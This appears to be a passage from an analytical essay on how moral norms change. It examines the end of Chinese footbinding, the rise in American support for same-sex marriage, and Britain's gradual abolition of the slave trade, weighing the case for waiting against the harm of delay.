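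In Appiah's account, people had long known about the girls' suffering and tolerated it. Attitudes changed when contact with foreigners led the literati to care about the opinion of outsiders, in whose eyes footbinding was a sign of backwardness rather than refinement. In a passage of his essay quoted in the blog post *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), he gives the pledge societies as a second essential reason for success, alongside shame, so his account overlaps with Mackie's.

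Shame worked quickly against footbinding, but some of it was directed at the victims. Liang Qichao, another reformer, spread an image of women with bound feet as parasites, beasts and slaves, which Brown's team says became the standard view.

### Bossen and Gates on factory cloth

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), look for the cause in the household economy. They and their colleagues interviewed about 1,800 elderly women in villages across northern and southwestern China. Many village families depended on selling thread, cloth and other handwork, and girls began to spin at six or seven, about the age when their mothers bound their feet. Bossen and Gates argue that binding kept a lively child sitting at a spinning wheel. One eighty-year-old woman recalled that neighbours brought her cotton and paid for the finished thread in money or steamed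 bread.

On this account, binding ended when the handwork lost its value. It lasted longest where making cloth at home was still profitable, according to CNN's (2017) summary of the findings, and declined when cheaper factory goods arrived. Brown, who worked with Bossen and Gates, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that a new road or railway, rather than social pressure, had ended binding in the countryside. Some women remembered a time when raw cotton sold for more than the thread spun from it, so a mother no longer had an economic reason to keep her daughter spinning.

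### Evidence that separates the accounts

That the change was sudden seems to favour Mackie's explanation, but cheap cloth could also have pushed a marriage market past its tipping point. In the worked example, a fall of 16 points in the value of binding moves the tipping point from 50 families to 24, just as the campaign did, even if nobody's moral opinion has changed. A fall of more than 30 points would end binding without any pledge.

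The coastal cities also offer little help in choosing between the accounts. Missionaries, reformers, newspapers and textile mills all arrived there in the same decades, so each account predicts an early end. The inland villages are more informative because the campaigns hardly reached them. Gates's respondents almost never recalled any propaganda against binding. Mackie acknowledged this in a footnote shortly before his article went to press, but replied that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite, and that Gates's findings complemented his.

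Brown's team tested whether government bans reduced footbinding. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were no less likely to have had their feet bound than women who had not. This suggests that the bans had little effect, but the evidence is indirect, because the mothers who made the decision were dead and the interviewers could ask only the daughters what they had known. The interviewers also asked about bans but not about pledges.

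The evidence for the cloth account is also limited. In the statistical model for 11 provinces, girls who did handwork for sale were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as other girls, and in Sichuan they were 1.05 times as likely. Both differences are modest, and the first was no longer statistically significant when the researchers resampled their data. In the same 11 provinces, having a mother with bound feet was a stronger predictor than commercial handwork. The comparisons also cover only which girls had bound feet at a given time and place. To argue that cheap goods ended the practice, Brown's team relies mainly on maps of transport routes and the memories of old traders and villagers.

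The most direct test of Mackie's first step is whether binding improved a daughter's marriage prospects. Brown, Bossen and colleagues (2012), in *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, studied 7,314 rural women and found evidence against the belief that binding helped a daughter marry into a better-off family. The 2018 study also found that, for most women, binding made no difference to whether they married at all. Mackie could answer that a penalty for natural feet might exist only while nearly everyone binds, and most of these women were born after 1905, when binding was ceasing to be nearly universal. He would find it harder to explain why women went on believing that binding led to a better marriage even as families gave it up, since in his model the practice ends because that belief collapses.

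The cloth account is weakest for the elite, whose families did not depend on a young girl's thread for income. Brown's team warns against assuming that handwork was irrelevant even to them, but fewer than 4% of the women it interviewed came from educated families, too few to settle the point. The evidence fits best if honour and pledges mattered most among educated and urban families, and cheap cloth mattered most in inland villages. Marriage and work may both have mattered at the start of the practice too. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, find that footbinding became more common where men had more chances to rise socially, which intensified competition for husbands, and less common where families had more to lose from a drop in women's labour.

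### Speed, evidence and time to deliberate

On any of these accounts, footbinding ended very quickly after a very long period in which people could have deliberated about it. About seven centuries passed between the Song-dynasty protest and the pledge societies. The reformers who acted did not have to work out the case against binding in a hurry, because earlier generations had already made it. Many village mothers may have deliberated much less. If they stopped because thread no longer sold, their change was closer to value drift, though in a direction that most people would endorse on reflection.

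The case also suggests that slow change does not by itself lead to correction. Binding took centuries to spread, and the harm was visible in every girl within weeks. Almost a quarter of the women with bound feet whom Brown's team interviewed said their feet had become infected. Parents had time and evidence, but for most of the period they had no way to coordinate with one another to stop.

Adopting natural feet quickly was also unusually safe. Everyone could see how women lived with them, because Manchu women, foreigners and many of the poorest Chinese had never bound their feet. The main uncertainty was whether a particular daughter would find a husband, and a family that left her feet natural at six would have to wait ten years or more to find out. By then, at the pace of change in Ting Hsien, many of its neighbours would have made the same choice. The pledge dealt with this delay by promising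 husbands in advance.

A norm with hidden or delayed effects would lack these advantages. Footbinding itself had one such effect, more falls in old age. Among Beijing women aged eighty or older, 38% of those with bound feet had fallen in the previous year, compared with 19% of those with normal feet, according to a report on the website of the Museum of the City of San Francisco. If this had been the only harm, parents would have waited more than seventy years to see any sign of it. A harmful new norm could pass its tipping point in twenty years, and people who doubted it would then have to conform for the same reason Chinese parents did.

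Once a norm is universal, people may also fail to recognise harm they experience every day. Mackie describes an interviewer in Sudan who asked women with the most severe form of genital cutting whether they urinated normally. They said yes, but when she asked how long it took, they said about fifteen minutes. They had never known anyone for whom it was different. Chinese reformers, by contrast, could point to the rest of the world, where women did not bind their feet.

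### Coercion in the later campaigns

The later campaigns used legal bans and enforcement as well as persuasion. Kang and his allies obtained an imperial ban in 1898, which the court soon withdrew and then restored in 1905. The new republic banned binding again in 1912. Warlords such as Yan Xishan in Shanxi and Feng Yuxiang in Hebei and Henan, along with other authorities of the period, sent soldiers to suppress the practice or inspectors to fine families whose girls or women had bound feet.

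Many women unbound their feet before an inspector came and bound them again after he left. In the survey data, women who had heard of a ban were more likely to have unbound their feet at some point, but the researchers found no such link in the two counties where they could be confident that unbinding was permanent. Women whose arches had been broken in childhood could not walk without the bandages. They could not fully unbind their feet or reverse the deformity, but they or their families could still be fined for it.

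## Same-sex marriage in the United States

An American could come to accept same-sex marriage without waiting for the neighbours, whereas a Chinese family that gave up footbinding on its own put its daughter's marriage prospects at risk. Pollsters have also asked Americans about same-sex marriage since 1988, so, unlike with footbinding, there is a survey record of support growing from a small minority to a large majority.

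### Four decades of polls

The longest series comes from the General Social Survey, which has interviewed national samples of adults since 1972. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) reports that the share who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. Support was 31% in 2004, 39% in 2008 and 49% in 2012, according to Demo Memo (2013), a blog on demographic statistics. Measured from 1988, the adoption time was therefore at least 24 years, and it would be longer if measured from a smaller minority.

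Public opinion rarely changes as fast as it did on same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld, a sociologist at Stanford, measured the change in 483 attitudes that the survey had tracked for at least ten years. The median attitude changed by 0.24 percentage points a year, while approval of same-sex marriage changed by 1.76 points a year. None of the other attitudes changed as much in total, although election surveys show that a few attitudes to civil rights changed faster for a shorter time in the 1960s and 1970s.

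The polling company Gallup (2026) found that support for same-sex marriage was 27% in 1996, first reached a majority in 2011 and peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. It then fell to 69%, 68% and, in May 2026, 65%. The latest poll has a margin of error of four points, so the fall is barely larger than chance could produce, but it has continued through three polls in a row. The early figures are also less certain than they look. In May 2004, Gallup found 42% support after asking about gay rights in general, but only 32% that July, when it left those questions out.

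Republicans account for most of the decline since the peak. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* reports that their support fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025. By 2026 it was 37%, compared with 87% among Democrats. Independents' support fell from 76% to 67% between 2025 and 2026, more than Republicans' did, although *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) describes independents as largely stable. Some of that drop may be noise, because each group had only a few hundred people.

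### Replacement or change of mind

A population's average view can shift because younger generations replace older ones or because people change their minds. Researchers can separate the two by comparing people born in the same years across successive surveys, without tracking individuals over time.

In this invented example, two generations, equal in number, make up the adult population at any time.

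| | First survey | 25 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest generation | 10% in favour | no longer alive |
| Middle generation | 20% | 45% |
| Youngest generation | not yet adult | 55% |
| All adults | 15% | 50% |

Support rose by 35 points between the two surveys. It rose by 25 points in the middle generation, which appears in both surveys, so changed minds account for 25 points of the total. The other 10 points come from generational replacement, because each generation is 10 points more favourable than the one before it. If nobody had changed their mind and the gap between generations had stayed the same, the second survey would have found 20% support in the middle generation and 30% in the youngest, or 25% overall. At that rate, support would have taken almost 90 years to reach 50%.

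Real surveys include people of every age, so researchers fit a regression with two slopes, one for year of birth and one for year of survey. They multiply the first by the change in the average birth year and the second by the number of years between the surveys. The method can't separate either result from the effects of ageing, and it shows only net change, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

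The sociologist Dawn Baunach (2012) decomposed the rise in support for same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2010 in this way and found that cohort replacement explained only about a third of it. Support among older Americans also suggests that many people changed their minds. In 2012, 30% of Americans aged 67 or older supported same-sex marriage. This group was at least 43 in 1988, when 12% of all adults supported it.

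Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used a related question that goes back further, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, and the balance between the two processes changed along the way:

| | Change within generations | Cohort replacement |
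|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

(The components are regression estimates and do not add up exactly to the observed change.)

Public opinion seemed stable until 1991 because two opposing trends cancelled out. Young adults were more accepting than the people they replaced, but people within each generation were becoming less accepting. Most of the later acceleration came from a reversal of this second trend, from a loss of 0.3 points a year before 1991 to a gain of 1.3 after 2002. Generational replacement also sped up over the same period, from about 0.3 points a year to 0.5.

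### Most attitudes stay settled

Such changes of mind are unusual. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. It tested whether people who changed their answer in the second interview kept the new answer in the third. If adults have settled views and their answers only vary around them, about half of those who change their answer should change it back.

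Between the first two interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion. In the third interview, 147 of them still gave the new answer. About 129 would have done so even if everyone's views were settled, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. Most of the 183 questions showed a similarly low rate of lasting change, and 40% showed no sign of it.

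All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey call perhaps their most striking pattern. They suggest that the issue's prominence made more people than usual open to revising their views. Support for legal marijuana also rose steeply in those years, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. A fast rise in the polls therefore does not by itself mean that many people have changed their minds.

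Four years may be too short to catch slower changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels to dispute the conclusion that adults rarely change in lasting ways, citing changes after major life events. Small yearly changes also add up when they run in one direction. The 21-point change that Kranjac and Wagmiller found within generations between 2002 and 2018 amounts to a net 1.3% of adults a year.

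A society can therefore change a value faster than its members are replaced. Even in the extreme case described earlier, cohort replacement alone took thirty years to produce a majority. Support for same-sex marriage came close to a majority in 24 years, although only 62% of adults under 36 supported it by then. But this was one of the fastest shifts on record, and to rise from 12% to 50% in one decade, support would have had to grow more than twice as fast as it did on average. Opinion can move that fast over short periods. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77% to 66% between 1991 and 1993.

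### From *Baker v. Nelson* to *Obergefell*

The debate over same-sex marriage began long before polls showed a change in public opinion. In 1970 Richard Baker and James McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis. The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against them in *Baker v. Nelson* (1971), reasoning that marriage had united men and women for raising children since the book of Genesis. The US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in one sentence.

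AIDS made the question urgent in the 1980s, when gay men discovered that without marriage they might have no right to visit a dying partner in hospital or to inherit from him. In 1989 the journalist Andrew Sullivan made a conservative case for same-sex marriage, arguing that it would encourage commitment. That year two lawyers in the gay rights movement, Thomas Stoddard and Paula Ettelbrick, debated whether gay people should want marriage at all. Ettelbrick feared that it would draw them into an institution they had reason to criticise and leave unmarried couples without protection.

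Hawaii's highest court ruled in 1993 that the state needed a compelling reason to refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples. Congress responded in 1996 with the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied such marriages federal recognition. Massachusetts became the first state to marry same-sex couples in May 2004, after its highest court ordered it to. By 2008 opponents had won nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and several scholars thought that pressing for marriage was likely to backfire. In 2012 voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in 2015, by five votes to four, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

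Americans had about forty years to debate same-sex marriage between *Baker* and the first lasting majority in favor of it. Few did for most of that time, because few politicians raised the subject and most gay people kept their relationships hidden.

### Evidence from the first states

From 2004 to 2015, some states married same-sex couples and others did not, so people in the states that waited could look at the results elsewhere. Massachusetts was in effect an experiment in living, John Stuart Mill's term for trying out a way of life to learn whether it is good. The Williams Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, cites a count of fifteen states in which *Obergefell* is a source of the right to marry.

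The experiment first influenced people in Massachusetts itself. Opponents, supported by Governor Mitt Romney and the Catholic Church, tried to reverse the court's decision by amending the state constitution. But by then married same-sex couples lived in nearly every legislative district, and campaigners introduced them to their legislators, some of whom had never spoken to an openly gay person. According to Rosenfeld, the amendment campaign weakened over time, and it had failed by 2007.

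Because states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, researchers can also separate the effect of the law from national trends. Suppose marriages between men and women fell by 3% in a state after it changed its law and by 5% over the same years in states that did not. The comparison between states suggests that the law raised the number of these marriages by two percentage points relative to the trend, whereas looking only at the first state would suggest that the law reduced it. This method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is uncertain because the early states were more liberal than the rest. It would also miss any effect that crossed state lines, such as a change in how the whole country thought about marriage.

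Romney had told Congress that same-sex marriage might affect the development of children and "thereby future society as a whole", according to Good Morning America's *20 years of marriage rights for same-sex couples. Research disputes apocalyptic fears*. Others predicted that it would weaken marriage between men and women. In 2024, Benjamin Karney and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested these predictions by reviewing 96 studies and running their own analyses.

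Karney's team found no harm to different-sex couples from same-sex marriage. After states legalized it, the number of marriages rose by more than the new same-sex marriages could explain, and there was no consistent evidence of more divorce, according to Axios' *Study* (2024). High school seniors' attitudes to marriage became, if anything, slightly more positive, according to RAND's *Same-sex marriage has caused no harms to different-sex couples* (2024). The team also looked for a backlash in attitudes to same-sex marriage itself and found none, according to Psychology in Action's *Same-Sex Marriage in the United States*.

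Some predictions about the effects of same-sex marriage could be tested sooner than others. Changes in marriage and divorce rates could appear within a few years, before most states had decided the issue. Predictions about how children turn out take about twenty years to test, and when national support reached half in 2012, the oldest children born to married same-sex couples in Massachusetts were eight. Some evidence already existed because same-sex couples had raised children long before they could marry, but a majority came to support same-sex marriage before the full results for children were known.

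The new norm also limited the risk, because it allowed same-sex couples to marry without requiring anything of anyone else. By 2025 the country had more than 800,000 married same-sex couples, a little over 1% of all married couples. People who disapproved could keep their own marriages as they were. A new norm about how everyone should raise children would leave much less of the old practice in place.

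### Reasons or social signals

The sequence of events can support the hopeful view that deliberation goes quickly after a period of contact and argument. Rosenfeld's data on contact with gay people are the best evidence for this view. In 1985, 23% of Americans said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance, and by 2008, 67% did. This share passed half around 1995, about 17 years before approval of same-sex marriage did. In his statistical model, someone with a 35% chance of supporting same-sex marriage would have a 53% chance after gaining such a friend, with age, party and region held constant. However, gay people were more likely to come out to friends they expected to be sympathetic, so some of the difference may exist because supporters were more likely to learn that a friend was gay.

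People's own explanations also fit this reading. When the Pew Research Center asked people who had changed their minds why, about a third said they knew someone gay, as The Society Pages reports. A quarter said they had grown older or more open, or had thought about it more. The absence of harm in Massachusetts was not a common answer, so the evidence from the early states may have mattered more to legislators and judges than to the public.

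The less flattering reading is that opinion followed social signals more than reasons. Opposition began to soften in all generations at once around 1992, although no decisive new argument appeared that year. But Bill Clinton, who was campaigning for president, promised to let gay people serve in the military and spoke of them as part of a common America. Rosenfeld thinks this mattered but grants that the timing does not prove it. Some respondents also told Pew that same-sex marriage had come to seem inevitable, which is a reason to stop resisting a norm but not to think it right.

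Signals from political leaders explain the later rise in support less well, because most of those signals were against same-sex marriage itself. Clinton signed the Defense of Marriage Act, and John Kerry, the Democratic candidate in 2004, opposed same-sex marriage in Massachusetts. Barack Obama endorsed it in May 2012, a year after Gallup first found majority support. The campaign's opponents also had more money to spend. In the early 1990s, the leading national groups against gay rights raised over ten times as much as the leading groups in favour.

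Both readings can apply when contact with gay people changes someone's view. A man who learns that his sister is gay may change his view out of loyalty, without weighing any argument. But he also learns something relevant about how gay people live, which may contradict what he had heard from politicians and preachers. Lee and Mutz (2018) point out that scholars know much about who supports same-sex marriage but little about what changed people's views, so nobody can say how many changed in each way. The long delay between contact and approval makes it unlikely that most people merely followed a fashion, and it suggests that the quick part of the change depended on decades of slower change before it.

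The decline since 2023 is easier to explain by signals. Republican support kept falling after the RAND review found none of the predicted harms. Metro Weekly cautions that social liberals may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. That would lower support among Republicans but not national support, which has also fallen. Amid a political fight over transgender rights, the share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable dropped from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026. That fight may also have lowered support for same-sex marriage without anyone finding a new fault in it.

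Lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, though most made little progress, and the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to reconsider *Obergefell*. The replacement of older generations by younger ones still works against opponents. In the 2026 poll, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 or older. In 2024, Gallup expected support to eventually grow again if young adults kept their views and later generations shared them.

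## Gradual and immediate abolition of the British slave trade

While most of the United States waited to see the effects of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts, same-sex couples in the other states could not marry, and some died before the evidence reassured others and the law changed. Britain's delay in ending the slave trade did far greater harm, because the trade in Africans continued for fifteen years after the House of Commons voted to end it.

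### The vote of 1792

Quakers sent Parliament the first petition against the slave trade in 1783. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the Commons, lost his first motion for abolition in April 1791 by 163 votes to 88. Over the following year more than 500 petitions arrived, and on 2 April 1792 he moved for abolition again. Henry Dundas, the home secretary and the government's political manager in Scotland, presented Edinburgh's petition that day, according to The Diary's contemporary report, *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*. He then moved to insert "gradually" into Wilberforce's motion.

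The Commons accepted the amendment by 193 votes to 125, then passed the amended motion by 230 to 85 (Mullen 2021, *Henry Dundas*). Abolition had gone from a minority view to a majority view among MPs in a year, and only nine years had passed since the first petition.

Three weeks later, Dundas proposed to end the trade on 1 January 1800. Jamaica's planters claimed that without new arrivals their enslaved workforce would shrink, partly because fewer than half of the island's 250,000 enslaved people were women. Dundas's plan would have barred ships from carrying more males than females, or anyone over twenty, so that births could eventually replace imports. Charles James Fox, a leading abolitionist, was disgusted that the plan endorsed trafficking women and children for this purpose. The Commons brought the end date forward to 1 January 1796, and Dundas withdrew from the proceedings.

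The House of Lords then stalled by voting 63 to 36 in May 1792 to hold its own inquiry, although the Commons had already spent two years gathering evidence on the trade. The Lords heard witnesses for six days and stopped in June without a vote. The Duke of Clarence, a son of George III, told them that the trade should not end at all. *Royal Attitudes to the Atlantic Slave Trade and Abolition*, published in the English Historical Review (2023), describes the silver-gilt ice pails, candelabra and tureens that Jamaica's Assembly later gave him in thanks.

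War with France began in February 1793. Wilberforce's next attempts to end the whole trade failed in the Commons, by 78 votes to 61 in 1795 and by 74 to 70 in March 1796, two months after the trade was due to stop. In 1804 a member complained that Parliament had never followed up its 1792 resolutions, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The Abolition Act passed in 1807, by 100 votes to 36 in the Lords and 283 to 16 in the Commons.

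### How many people the delay affected

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* database estimates how many Africans each country's ships took on board. Its public summary groups the numbers into periods of 25 years, so the total between the proposed end in 1796 and the actual end in 1807 takes some arithmetic:

1. Mullen, using the same database, counts about 583,000 people on British ships from 1793 until the trade ended.
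2. The summary gives 283,959 for 1801–1825, nearly all of them before the ban took effect.
3. That leaves about 299,000 for the eight years from 1793 to 1800, or some 37,400 a year.
4. At that rate, British ships took about 187,000 people on board in the five years from 1796 to 1800.
5. Adding the 284,000 from after 1800 gives about 471,000.

The fourth step assumes that the volume of trade was the same in each of the eight years. Using the lower average for 1776 to 1800 would give a total of about 434,000. The same method gives totals for other end dates.

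| If the trade had ended at the start of | Africans embarked on British ships after that date |
|---|---|
| 1793, close to Wilberforce's immediate abolition | about 583,000 |
| 1796, the date the Commons chose | about 471,000 |
| 1800, the date Dundas proposed | about 321,000 |

Even if Parliament had kept to the Commons' timetable, over 100,000 people would have boarded British ships between 1793 and 1796.

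An earlier ban would not have saved all of these people, because slave traders from other countries might have bought some of them. Opponents of abolition often predicted this, and later figures partly support them. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried about 673,000 people in 1776–1800 and 1,161,000 in 1801–1825. The total trade of all nations fell by only 7% between the two periods, although Britain had accounted for 37% of it in the first. But Brazil's demand was growing for reasons other than British abolition, and British ships would have been harder to replace in the 1790s, when the war had shut down much of the French trade.

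Announcing an end date can also increase the harm done before that date. Two days after the 1792 vote, the London abolition committee warned that the delay would bring "redoubled Cruelties" on the African coast. In 1795 Dundas himself argued that planters needed time to import enough people to secure their future workforce.

### Whether Dundas delayed abolition

In 2021, Edinburgh's council approved a plaque for the city's monument to Dundas that attributes the enslavement of more than half a million Africans to his actions. Historians disagree about whether he deserves this blame. Fyfe (2025) notes in *Politics, Patronage and Personal Ties* that some would remember him for supporting abolition and others for delaying it.

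The Henry Dundas Committee for Public Education on Historic Scotland, which defends Dundas's reputation, says that Wilberforce's motion was heading for certain defeat until Dundas amended it. The vote totals support this. No record survives of how each member voted, but the totals fit a House with three groups. About 85 members opposed any abolition, and the 125 who voted against the amendment probably wanted immediate abolition. If the 85 backed the amendment as the lesser evil, the other 108 of its 193 supporters were gradualists. The gradualists and the 125 add up to 233, almost exactly the number who voted for the amended motion. In such a House, immediate abolition was about 35 votes short of a majority.

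Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, also wrote in a letter that he thought his side would have won a majority if Dundas had not added "the fatal word gradual". Mullen cites the letter and accepts that the amendment was an important precondition for abolition, though it also allowed years of delay.

His stronger evidence is what Dundas did next. Within a week of the vote, Dundas was negotiating with Jamaican planters and merchants in London. In 1794 he told Wilberforce that he had used all his influence to keep the subject out of Parliament, at least during the war. He spoke against the 1796 bill, which would have passed if three of its opponents had switched sides. By then the government had a stake in the trade, because it bought about 13,400 enslaved men for its West India regiments between 1795 and 1808.

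McCarthy (2022), in *Bad History*, replies that Dundas had much less control than this suggests. Of Scotland's 45 MPs, only 12 voted against the 1796 bill, one voted for it, and 31, plus Dundas himself, did not vote. Wilberforce's own supporters were careless about attending. Above all, the king and most of the Lords were hostile, and the revolution in France and the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) had made any reform look dangerous. McCarthy points out that the historian Roger Anstey, whom Mullen cites, blamed Dundas only for the bill's failure in the Commons and thought the Lords a more serious obstacle.

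Both sides can be partly right. The amendment probably won the only majority available in 1792, but Dundas then helped prevent that majority from achieving anything. Even if he had supported the bill in 1796, the Lords would probably have blocked it, so the plaque overstates his responsibility.

The Commons resolution also had no legal force. Dundas thought that abolition needed the cooperation of colonial legislatures, which planters dominated. But according to Mullen's 2021 blog post for Edinburgh University Press, Fox observed in 1796 that Dundas's plan had not won "one proselyte among the West Indians". The historian Dale Porter, whom McCarthy cites, thinks a law like the one Dundas planned could have ended the trade by 1800 whether or not the planters cooperated. In March 1792, the Danish government similarly decreed an end to the Danish trade from 1803, and the ban took effect on time.

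### From gradual emancipation to apprenticeship

The Act of 1807 banned the trade but freed nobody in the colonies. In May 1823, when the Commons debated a plan for gradual emancipation, one supporter said that cautious men had once prepared such plans, including Dundas and even Edmund Burke, famous for his defence of tradition. In a speech recorded in Hansard, he claimed that if Parliament had passed the plan that reached it, half the slaves in the West Indies would by then have been free. The government instead asked the colonial legislatures to improve conditions. Hansard shows that MPs were still arguing ten years later about whether those legislatures had done anything.

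Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, lost patience much sooner. In her pamphlet *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* (1824), she called gradualism a masterpiece of "satanic policy". She argued that people who could accept slavery for one more year, or even one more month, could be led step by step to accept it indefinitely, and that enslaved people had a right to freedom whether or not planters were ready. She also proposed a boycott of West Indian sugar, which required no Act of Parliament. The national Anti-Slavery Society had "gradual abolition" in its full name until 1830, when it dropped the phrase under pressure from women's societies that shared her view.

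After a large uprising in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32, Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. When it took effect in August 1834, only children under six became free at once. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to work for the former owner without pay for up to 45 hours a week, until 1838 for domestic servants and skilled workers and until 1840 for field workers. Supporters presented this as preparation for freedom. The former owners received £20 million in compensation, according to Historic Environment Scotland (2018), while the people they had enslaved received nothing. The Act also excluded Ceylon, St Helena and the territories of the East India Company, according to Historic England's *The Slave Trade and Abolition*.

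Apprenticeship prepared people poorly for freedom. Magistrates could send apprentices to workhouses, where some had to climb treadmills under the whip. James Williams, a young Jamaican apprentice, wrote in a narrative published in 1837 that apprentices were punished more than they had been as slaves. The Quaker campaigner Joseph Sturge published similar testimony after visiting the West Indies to investigate the system. Under pressure, the colonial legislatures freed all remaining apprentices on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers. This was 46 years after the Commons first voted to abolish the slave trade gradually.

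Antigua's legislature skipped apprenticeship and freed all enslaved people in 1834, without the revolt or economic collapse that many planters had predicted. Antigua is an imperfect comparison for Jamaica, because its planters owned nearly all the usable land and most freed people had to keep working for them, whereas many in Jamaica could move to land of their own. Jamaica's sugar output fell steeply after 1838, but planters bore most of the loss, and two more years of forced labour would only have postponed the decline.

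### The urgency objection

Martin Luther King made the best-known general case against patience in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963). Eight white clergymen had called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, unwise and untimely. King answered that he had heard "Wait!" for years and that the word had "almost always meant 'Never.'"

King argued in his letter that delay harmed Black Americans, who had already waited more than 340 years for their rights. He thought that those who recommend delay are rarely the ones harmed by it, and that it was easy for people who had never suffered under segregation to advise waiting. He also rejected the idea that time by itself heals injustice, because he saw time as neutral and thought opponents of change could use it as well as reformers could.

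The enslaved people on the ships had no vote in Parliament, while about sixty MPs in 1792 had West Indian connections. The planters and merchants used the time better than the abolitionists did. In 1792–93 they spent over £2,000 defending the trade, twice as much as the abolitionists spent attacking it.

Delay also did little to improve deliberation. The Lords wanted to hear again what the Commons had already heard, and the later debates mostly repeated arguments from 1791. The historian David Richardson, whom McCarthy cites, describes the final campaign as focused on the national interest, with little about the immorality of the trade. Between 1792 and 1807, political conditions changed much more than the moral argument did.

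Nobody can apply King's argument to a wrong they have not yet recognised, but the philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that such wrongs are probably happening now. His first reason is that most past societies committed grave wrongs on a large scale without realising it, so it would be surprising if the present one were an exception.

His second reason is that a society can go wrong in many ways, for instance in how it treats animals, prisoners, foreigners or future generations. Even if each mistake is unlikely, the chance of avoiding all of them may be small. Suppose there are 20 possible mistakes, each with a 5% chance of being real. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. They probably aren't independent, because many of them depend on a few basic questions, such as whose suffering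 counts. If all 20 depended on a single question, the chance would stay at 5%.

If Williams is right, each year before a society discovers its moral error adds to the harm. He concludes that finding moral mistakes is urgent and that societies should keep resources and flexibility in reserve so that they can change quickly once they find one. A similar argument about the harm of delay applies to proposals to slow down AI.

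Williams wants people to work out sooner which norms are wrong, so his conclusion does not support every kind of fast change. Value drift could speed up without anyone learning anything. If norms changed at random, doubling the speed would lead a society to leave its present mistakes sooner but also to make new ones sooner.

### Backlash

Gradualists reply that people resist reforms that move faster than public opinion. Dundas warned in 1794 that the colonies would see even a partial ban as an attack on their legislative rights and would not submit "unless compelled". Parliament compelled them in 1807, and no colony rebelled. But by then Britain had beaten the French fleet at Trafalgar and had a government that favoured abolition, so the outcome doesn't prove that compulsion would have been safe in 1794.

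Abolition faced a backlash in the 1790s because events in France and Saint-Domingue alarmed British conservatives, who came to see abolitionists as allies of revolution. The speed of the reform did not cause the backlash. If anything, it counts against gradualism, because a slower reform leaves more time for circumstances to become unfavourable. The 1792 resolution gave the trade almost four more years, and war with France broke out after ten months.

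Reformers can also reduce resistance by paying opponents instead of delaying the reform. Dundas's plan of April 1792 included payments to merchants for their losses, but the prime minister, William Pitt, opposed such payments and removed them. In 1833 Parliament gave slave owners both money and years of unpaid labour. Compensating slaveholders was unjust to the people they had enslaved, but delay made those people bear the burden of reducing the slaveholders' resistance.

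### Known wrongs and untested norms

A better reply distinguishes between ending a known wrong and adopting an untested norm. The slave trade's cruelty was obvious, so another twenty years of observation could have taught people little more. A new way of raising children may have effects that nobody can see for decades. On this view, King was right about segregation, and patience still makes sense for untested norms.

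MPs themselves distinguished between whether the slave trade was wrong and how and when to end it. In a later speech reprinted in African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011), a member said that both Houses had almost unanimously judged the trade contrary to justice, humanity and sound policy, despite their differences over method and timing. He overstated the agreement, since some MPs claimed that Africans were better off in the West Indies. But even Dundas called the trade unjust while he opposed abolishing it.

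Ending an old practice always means starting a new one, so gradualists could accept that the trade was wrong and still say that nobody had tried running a sugar colony without it. Dundas said that he wanted to prove "gradually and experimentally" that abolition could work. Anyone who wants to delay a reform can likewise describe ending a known wrong as adopting an untested norm.

It helps to ask what remains uncertain and who would suffer if the reform went wrong. Suppose a reform prevents a certain amount of harm each year if it is right, and causes the same amount if it is wrong. Finding out which takes 25 years, and repealing a mistaken reform takes five more. If *p* is the probability that the reform is right, waiting leads on average to 25 × *p* years' worth of harm, and acting at once leads to 30 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 55%, so someone who is 90% sure should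 act at once. But if a mistaken reform did ten times as much harm per year as a right one prevented, acting at once would require about 92% confidence.

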